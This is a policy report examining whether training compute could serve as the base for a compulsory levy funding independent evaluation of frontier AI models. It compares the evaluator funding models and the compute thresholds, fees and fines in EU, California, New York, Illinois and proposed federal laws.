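# Training compute as the basis for charging AI developers to fund independent evaluation

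## What a levy on training compute would be

A levy on training compute would be a compulsory charge on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The proceeds would pay outside bodies to test these models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Each company's charge would depend on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations its computers carried out to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act and California law already use training compute to decide which developers have duties, so large developers already need to know roughly how much they use.

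### Where evaluators' money comes from

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ perhaps a few hundred people full-time to test the most advanced models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had between 21 and 50 staff. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Evaluators outside government relied mostly on philanthropy and payments from developers.

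Public funding means evaluators don't depend on the developer for money, but it has weaknesses. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want licensed bodies to do the testing. They think it may be wise to shield whoever issues the licences from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and they look for a way to pay for this without burdening taxpayers.

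Donations raise a different worry, which is whether the public would trust an evaluator funded by them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism (a philanthropic movement much concerned with risks from AI) and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The paper gives no case of an evaluator softening a finding to please a donor, but its argument is about public trust, and the ties are enough to make that a fair question.

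Payment by the developer is the most direct conflict of interest, and it is also the source of the large sums. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that, to be independent,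 evaluators must hold no equity in the company they test and must not depend on it financially.

A billion dollars over five years averages $200 million a year from a single developer, so a shortage of money is not the only problem. The developer also decides whether to spend it, on whom, and for how long. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could get it from another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

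### A pooled fund, and the terms for describing one

The usual remedy is a shared fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, Tech Policy Press, July 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund into which the leading companies would pay. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Top companies' capital spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie put in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American firm. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it.

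Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could start the scheme by enlarging its existing AI safety fund. The fund's record is not very encouraging. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and several philanthropies have put in a little over $10 million since October 2023, about what one company would pay at the bottom of the plan's range. The latest round gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients out of over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some recipients, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, were evaluators, but the grants paid for particular research projects and not for a standing capacity to test each new model. Koivula and Tlaie had cited the fund's outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, as a precedent for independent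 management, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money itself since then. The remaining money will go to narrowly scoped research.

A levy is a payment that a law requires a defined group to make, and in this report the proceeds are reserved for evaluation. The levy base is the quantity that each payer's charge is calculated from. The threshold is the cutoff that determines who is covered. The schedule is the rule that converts the levy base into a sum of money.

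Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary contribution whose base is capital spending and whose schedule is a flat 0.05%. Kalkar and colleagues propose a true levy, a mandatory "evaluation fee" that takes account of how much evaluation work each family of models will probably need, sorted into bands, with a sliding scale so that smaller firms pay less. They modelled it on the fees that fund the US body overseeing company auditors and the fees that drug companies pay towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. A levy on training compute would also be mandatory and paid into a common fund, but its base would be compute.

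Changing the levy base does not by itself make evaluation more independent. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the fund's administrator protects independence by selecting, assigning and paying the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators have any part in the administrator's governance. If developers controlled the fund's board, evaluators would still depend on the companies they evaluate, however good the levy base was.

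The threshold determines which developers pay, and the base and schedule determine how much. Suppose a law covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the fund needs $11 million. Firm A has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and firm B has trained one with 2 × 10^27. Under a flat fee, each pays $5.5 million. Under a flat rate per FLOP, A pays $1 million and B pays $10 million, or half a cent per 10^18 FLOP. A third firm, with one model trained at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, pays nothing under either schedule. Training compute is the threshold in both cases, but it is also the levy base only under the rate per FLOP.

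A levy can use different measures for its threshold, which determines who pays, and its base, which determines how much they pay. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators commonly set thresholds by revenue or expenditure as well as by computing power, so a law could select payers by revenue and charge them by compute, or the reverse. Good evidence that training compute works as a threshold is only weak evidence that it works as a base, because a threshold has to be roughly right only near one point on the scale, while a base has to be right all the way up.

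### What the number counts

A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, so the same small space can hold very large or very small values. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. In this report, FLOP always means a count of operations, and speed is written as FLOP per second. A chip that performed 10^15 FLOP per second without pause would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days.

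The operations go into adjusting a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it produces for a given input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During training, software feeds tokens through the model, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each token requires arithmetic involving a large share of the parameters, so the number of operations rises with the size of the model and the amount of text. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the number of times the developer reuses the same data also affect the total.

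Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a vast and general body of text and gives the model most of its broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, does not change the parameters.

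These stages overlap. Reinforcement learning uses part of its computation to generate attempts, which is the same kind of computation as inference but is done for training. The balance between the stages has also shifted. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described initial training as the most compute-intensive part of development. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were warning that reinforcement learning and test-time compute (extra computation at inference, which improves answers) had grown in relative importance, and that tying a rule to one particular use of computing power "can be perilous". A levy on pretraining alone would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

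### A narrower purpose than a "FLOP tax"

Most published proposals for a "FLOP tax", a charge on computation, aim to raise general revenue or slow AI development. *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, an explainer from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists a FLOP tax, a robot tax and a token tax as possible ways to make up for the income tax that governments may lose when machines replace workers. Sastry and colleagues say that policy on computing power might be used to change the overall pace of AI progress, but they do not agree among themselves on whether it should be. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes a British levy on major training runs and on heavy use of finished models, with the money set aside for writers, artists and other creative rights holders.

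Funding evaluation is a narrower purpose, and a levy for it has to meet a stricter test. A tax for general revenue needs a base that is large and hard to hide, and it hardly matters whether that base is related to what the government buys. A tax meant to slow AI down is supposed to discourage training. An evaluation levy has to raise close to a known sum every year, because evaluators have salaries to pay even when nobody finishes a giant training run. Firm B can also reasonably ask why it owes ten times as much as firm A if testing the two models took the same number of weeks. Any training that the levy discourages or drives abroad is a further drawback.

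The task is easier because the sums are small. Squire Patton Boggs report the critics' view that a FLOP tax would discourage investment and move computing to places with lower taxes. That objection is serious for a tax meant to replace lost income tax, but much weaker for a charge of $10 million on a company with capital spending in the tens of billions. Brundage and colleagues, who decline to recommend any one way of paying auditors, think "even a small levy" could in some cases support a substantial expansion of the field.

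### The five premises

The case for training compute as the levy base rests on five premises. It needs all of them.

1. Lawmakers can define the quantity. They have to say whether the count includes failed runs, post-training, and the work that went into an older model on which the new one builds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a project expends, then leaving out the compute behind pre-existing open resources and activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. Each exclusion is sensible enough for a threshold. Under a levy each one is also a discount, and developers will have a reason to describe more of their work in those terms.

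2. Developers can measure it, and outsiders can at least estimate it. Sastry and colleagues held in 2024 that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". How easily depends on the precision required. If firm B puts its total at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP when the truth is 2 × 10^27, it is still far above the threshold and its legal duties do not change. Its bill at the flat rate drops from $10 million to $7.5 million.

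3. An authority can check the figures that developers declare. An honest mistake and a convenient one look the same from outside, and a charge per FLOP rewards the convenient kind. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and includes the size of the computing resources used for training among the things a trusted system might confirm. It presents such a system as something still to develop.

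4. Training compute follows something worth charging for. There are three candidates. It might follow the cost of evaluating the model, which would make the levy a fee for a service. It might follow the risk the model poses, so that those who create more danger pay more towards finding it. Or it might follow the developer's means, which would make the levy a rough charge on ability to pay. The literature on thresholds helps only so far here. The task of a threshold, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* frames it, is to identify the models that pose the greatest dangers and so deserve a regulator's attention. That takes a quantity that separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A flat rate per FLOP assumes a good deal more, namely that ten times the compute means ten times the cost, the risk or the money.

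5. A schedule can turn the count into the right sum with tolerable side effects. The fund's administrator has to be able to forecast the income, and the split between firms has to be one that they and the public will accept. The gains from splitting a training run in two, stopping just short of a line or moving abroad also have to stay smaller than the trouble of doing it. Much depends on the shape of the schedule. Bands and caps could soften the 1-to-10 ratio between firms A and B, at the price of weakening the link between the bill and the compute that was meant to justify it.

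## Laws that use training compute to decide duties and payments

Legislators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have all used training compute to decide which AI developers a law covers. Fewer have also decided to charge those developers. New York will bill large developers for the cost of running its AI safety law, and Illinois charges a fee for a filing, but no enacted law is known to base a developer's bill on the number of operations it used. A 2024 California bill came closer by setting fines as a percentage of the cost of training compute, but the governor vetoed it.

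### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then notify the European Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk on other grounds.

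A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider pays for this work itself. The Commission may run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts to carry them out, but the Act does not charge providers a levy to fund them. Fines under the Act depend on the size of the company and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

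A levy could use the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but providers' right to contest it would cause a problem if the fund had to raise a fixed sum. Each provider that won an exemption would increase what the others pay, whereas an exemption from a duty leaves other providers' duties unchanged.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The American laws count integer as well as floating-point operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, California and Illinois both define anyone who trains a model above the threshold as a "frontier developer" and place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $400 million that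 trained a model with 10^27 operations would therefore have lighter duties than a company with revenue above $500 million that used a fifth as many.

California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports, but it doesn't charge developers for state oversight. A fee would probably need a new statute, because SB 53, unlike New York's law, gives the agency in charge no broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

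### New York replaces compute cost with revenue

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sorted developers by the cost of their training compute. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, with a compute cost threshold of $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

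Hochul signed that version after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the compute-cost tests. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still attributes the $100 million compute-cost test to New York, which had already removed it.

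The switch changes who falls into the heavier tier. A start-up with almost no revenue that has spent $300 million on compute for a single model above 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the first version, but is an ordinary frontier developer under the second. The second version also drops the separate test for distilled models, so a cheap model that inherits much of a frontier model's ability is outside the law unless its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

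The first version of New York's law expressed training compute in dollars, which is close to what a compute levy would need. New York replaced that measure with revenue, which accountants already calculate every year. Revenue includes everything a company and its affiliates sell, whether or not it involves AI, so it is a poor guide to how much frontier training the company does. It is a better guide to whether the company can afford a compliance department, which is sensible to consider before imposing heavier duties.

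### New York's "pro rata shares"

The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also contains the provision closest to a levy in the enacted laws. Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid "the required share". The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, is to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act, including all direct and indirect costs.

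Pro rata means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. The choice of measure can greatly change what each firm pays. Suppose firms A and B from the earlier example had to share an administration cost of $11 million. B used ten times as much training compute as A, but A had revenue of $24 billion and B had $9 billion. A would pay $1 million and B $10 million if the cost were split by compute, compared with $8 million and $3 million if it were split by revenue.

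| Shares in proportion to | Firm A pays | Firm B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Revenue | $8 million | $3 million |
| Training compute | $1 million | $10 million |

All three would be pro rata, and A has as much reason to favour compute as B has to favour revenue.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the charge as a pro rata share of the oversight office's operating expenses, which determines the total but not how it is divided among developers. That office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a week later that large developers must pay assessments to fund state oversight, but gave no formula. It is unclear whether the department has settled on one.

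The office has the power to base the payments on training compute. The Act authorises it to adopt rules "as needed", which Davis Wright Tremaine contrast with California's law, and nothing in the payment clause rules out compute. However, a formula based on compute would need information that is not on the Act's list for the disclosure statement. The list covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not training compute or revenue, although the office may require further information on the form. Equal shares would need only a count of the registered companies, and anyone could check the calculation because the office must publish the list of those that have filed.

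Few developers will have to pay at first. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations when Illinois passed its law, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Several of those models will belong to the same company, and some developers will fall below the revenue threshold. With so few payers, one company leaving or joining would noticeably change everyone else's share, whichever basis the department picks.

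After a hearing, the office may charge a company that doesn't pay an amount equal to the assessments it owes, and may add $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its statement or correct false information in it. The daily charge is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The main sanction is that a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid.

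### New York's charge pays for administration

The assessment covers the cost of administering the Act's obligations. That means running the register, receiving incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models and, from 2028, writing an annual report. The New York State Senate text does not require the office to test models. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but they choose and pay those evaluators themselves.

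New York is setting up independent evaluation separately and funding it from other sources. Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, on the day the portal opened. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre will independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital funding.

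The state has a compulsory charge on frontier developers and a public body that evaluates frontier models, but the charge doesn't clearly fund that body. The charge pays for paperwork, while gifts and capital grants initially fund the testing. Capital grants usually cover buildings and equipment, but evaluators need salaries every year.

When the centre reviews a developer's framework for DIGIT, the department could try to recover the cost through the assessment as an indirect cost of administration. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities would be harder to justify on that basis, since the Act doesn't require developers to submit to such tests. Lawmakers who wanted the assessment to fund evaluation would do better to say so in the Act. They would need to add little else, because the Act already contains the list of payers, the power to assess them and the penalty for not paying.

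### Illinois: annual audits and a fee with an unconfirmed basis

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, copies the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden explains that it goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

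Because the developer retains the auditor, it chooses the auditor and normally pays it. A pooled fund is supposed to replace that arrangement. The audit covers compliance with the Act, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its published framework without learning much about what the model can do.

Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, also lists a "Disclosure Statement + Fee" among the Illinois requirements. Developers file the statement with the state's emergency management agency and renew it annually or when something material changes. The basis of the fee is unconfirmed. Filing fees are usually flat or based on processing costs, so this one may be too.

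### SB 1047 put a price on compute

California's SB 1047 is the best precedent for converting training compute into a dollar amount. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty attacks and similar harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a year before California adopted SB 53.

The 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that compute cost more than $100 million. It let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, levy fees, and it tied fines to the cost of the model's training compute.

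The fee clause was an ordinary cost-recovery provision. Fees had to cover the reasonable costs of administering the division's part of the law, and could not exceed them. The text mentioned a fee for submitting a certificate of compliance, but gave no rule for dividing costs among developers. The money would have gone into a special fund, and the division could have spent it only when the legislature appropriated it. If legislators had to release the income from an evaluation levy each year, that income would be subject to the political pressures that a dedicated levy is meant to avoid.

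More unusually, a court could impose a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later violations. The text based that cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. Cloud computing here means renting chips by the hour in someone else's data centre. The calculation requires the price per chip-hour and the number of operations a chip completes in an hour.

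A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during training performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, the compute costs about $139 million. The maximum fine would be $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one. For a model trained on twenty times as much compute, at the same price and speed, the compute cost and maximum fines would be twenty times larger.

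The legislature specified a public price and used it to convert a count of operations into a sum of money. A levy on training compute would need little else. Because the price was a market average, the calculation would have been the same whether a company owned its chips or rented them, and the state would not have had to audit what each developer paid for its hardware. With the same figures, the flat rate of half a cent per 10^18 FLOP that firms A and B paid in the earlier example comes to less than 0.4% of the cost of the compute. The bill's maximum penalty for a first violation was more than twenty-five times that.

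The method's weaknesses matter less for a fine than for a levy. The bill did not specify which chips or rental contracts the average covered, and prices differ between them. It also did not specify how many operations to expect from an hour of rental. A developer that gets half as much work out of each chip as another needs twice the chip-hours for the same number of operations, so it might appear to have spent twice as much. A court could deal with these questions in the rare case of a violation, and it could allow for doubt because the percentages were only maximums. Under a levy, the same questions would arise every year for every payer.

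Falling prices are another difficulty. If the rent in the example dropped from $2 to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million and fall below the bill's $100 million line, although the model would be identical. The bill would also have raised that line each year with inflation, so as prices fell, developers could have used even more compute without crossing it. The developer made the "reasonable" assessment of cost for the threshold, and a company close to the line would have had a reason to find a low price.

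The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 kept the fine formula, with its 10% and 30% ceilings, but limited it to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which the July text had given the power to charge fees.

Later laws did not base penalties on compute. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, whatever the size of the model.

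### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of this with a single national system. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers above it by revenue and spending. Over the previous 36 months, a "large" frontier developer must have both had gross revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards these totals.

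The spending test covers companies that the state laws put in the lighter tier. Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, far below the states' $500 million, so a heavily funded laboratory with modest sales would count as large. A laboratory with no sales would still not count, even if it had spent $20 billion. The bill defines AI development spending broadly, to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats the amounts in its accounts or for tax. This spending would be a serious alternative to compute as the base for a levy, because it is already in dollars and includes the staff, failed experiments and security work that a count of operations leaves out.

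The bill would let the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, and decide whether to raise them. Those advances let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is usually a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that. If a levy used the same threshold, developers of capable models trained with little compute could no longer have to pay, and the Under Secretary would have no power to bring them back in.

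The bill requires the Under Secretary to charge large frontier developers a fee that offsets the cost of administering its subsection on registration and disclosure. This small fee would cover little more than keeping a register, while New York's assessment covers the administration of its whole Act. The bill gives no formula for dividing the fee among developers. The penalty for not paying would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily penalty for a missing statement.

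The bill has a different arrangement for funding outside scrutiny. It would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor, provided that neither has a financial interest in the other and the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization". These bodies would do something closer to independent evaluation, judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and reporting at least every six months. Applicants for a licence would have to submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence if that independence were compromised, and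 would write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosing sources of income.

No clause specifies who pays these verifiers. Because the developer hires them, it presumably pays them, as it does the auditors. The bill therefore includes the licensed verifiers that Kalkar and colleagues want, but not the fund that would assign and pay them. A very large developer could choose among licensed verifiers, and each would know that it depended on the developer for future contracts. The bill's drafters seem aware of this danger, because they would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, to report every year on the market for verifiers and on threats to their independence. But a report is a weak remedy if the threat comes from developers paying their own verifiers. The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest might do more, but the bill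 doesn't specify what they must contain.

The bill would also put New York's assessment in doubt. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Most of the obligations that New York's assessment is meant to pay for administering are of these kinds. Even without the bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets for challenge under President Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI.

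### No enacted law is known to charge by the FLOP

None of the enacted laws uses training compute to calculate a levy, although the Illinois fee is still to be confirmed. The laws use compute as a threshold, and most add a financial test before imposing the heavier duties. New York could become the first to charge by compute, without new legislation, if its Department of Financial Services interpreted "pro rata" that way.

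| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Second test | Payment | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP; provider may contest | None | No levy; fines for violations | Fines: turnover or a fixed sum |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | No levy | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties and payment | Assessment for the cost of administration | "Pro rata"; basis not specified |
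| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | Fee with disclosure statement; developer hires its auditor | Fee: unconfirmed |
| California SB 1047, July 2024 text (vetoed) | 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million | Fees to a state division; fines for violations | Fees: the state's reasonable costs. Fines: up to 10%, then 30%, of compute cost |
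| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations; can only rise | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; for the top tier, $5 billion and $10 billion | Registration fee; developer hires auditors and verifiers | Fee: cost of registration, with no formula for shares |

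## Which operations count as training compute

Lawmakers can define training compute precisely enough to charge for it, but nobody wrote the current definitions for that purpose. The European Commission has published a detailed list of what to count and what to leave out, while California and New York each define it in a single sentence. Most disputes about what to count don't affect whether a model crosses a threshold, but under a levy each one would change how much a developer owes.

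### The European list and the American sentence

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an introductory passage that helps explain how to read the law, describes cumulative training compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the working rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

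Under the annex to the guidelines, a provider counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The provider also counts the compute used to train any existing weights that it merges into the new model or uses as a starting point.

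Under California's SB 53, training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier general-purpose model, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's amended law uses the same wording, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training can therefore push a model over the compute threshold even if pretraining stayed below it.

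| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Count, including rejected samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "parent" model used in distillation | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | Leave out | Not mentioned |
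| Experiments that taught only the engineers something | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Not mentioned |

Some of the operations that the American sentence does not mention are large. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the compute used to generate synthetic data for one model, phi-4, at about 25% of its pretraining compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives the older and more extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move for it to learn from took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from the move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would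 miss more than 99% of the arithmetic.

Erben and colleagues propose counting computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play meets the second condition, and so do the attempts that a language model makes during reinforcement learning. The American laws name reinforcement learning, which would naturally include those attempts, but a company paying by the FLOP would have a reason to argue that the laws cover only the parameter updates.

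California has a way to fill such gaps. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definition every year and recommend changes to the legislature, considering whether the wording is simple and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Some developers can already calculate their training compute without much trouble. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, adds up the compute used in each training phase for the purposes of the EU Act. Pretraining took 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, two later phases of training on longer texts together took about 1.4 × 10^21, and the total with post-training was 5.7 × 10^22. More than 95% of that total is pretraining, which everybody agrees to count. The disputes over which operations to count matter for developers who use much more compute in the later stages.

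### Seven principles for the count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is the most complete attempt at a general standard. It has seven rules, each with a practical reason.

1. Count everything the project expends, including discarded and repeated runs. Otherwise a developer can divide one project into several and report only the last.
2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed. A small team that downloads a free model hasn't spent what its creator spent, and may have no way of finding out how much that was. The paper makes a six-month exception for a developer's own open releases, so that nobody can publish a base model one day and build on it free of account the next.
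3. Leave out activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. A developer near a threshold would otherwise have a reason to skip them.
4. Allow reasonable estimates, since an exact count would cost more than it is worth.
5. Require itemised reports. A single total gives an authority almost nothing to check.
6. Use independent thresholds for cost and for compute, because the two drift apart as chips get cheaper.
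7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, because training methods change and developers learn to design around fixed rules.

Itemised reports would be even more useful under a levy than under a threshold. If developers reported separate figures for pretraining, synthetic data and each later stage, the authority could change what it excludes and recalculate every bill without asking them for anything new. Counting the whole project and exempting safety work are harder to adapt from a threshold to a levy.

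### Charging for safety training

Under a threshold rule, whether safety training counts matters only to a developer just below the threshold. A model with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training and 3 × 10^24 of safety training crosses 10^26 because of the safety training, so its developer might be tempted to do less of it. For a developer already at 2 × 10^27, more safety training would not change its duties.

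A levy per FLOP charges both of them for every operation of safety training. If firm B from the earlier example spent 5% of its 2 × 10^27 FLOP on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, $500,000 of its $10 million bill would be for that training. Charging for safety training to pay for safety testing seems perverse, but the deterrent is slight, because at half a cent per 10^18 FLOP the levy adds less than 0.4% to the cost of the compute.

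An exemption for safety training could easily do more harm. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety techniques from the count because they are often hard to distinguish from techniques that improve capabilities, and some do both. Reinforcement learning from human preferences makes a model less likely to help with a crime, but also more likely to follow ordinary instructions, which is what customers pay for. The exemption in *Practical Principles* covers only work done purely to reduce risk, and developers would have a strong incentive to interpret "purely" loosely. If B persuaded the authority that a fifth of its training was for safety, it would save $2 million.

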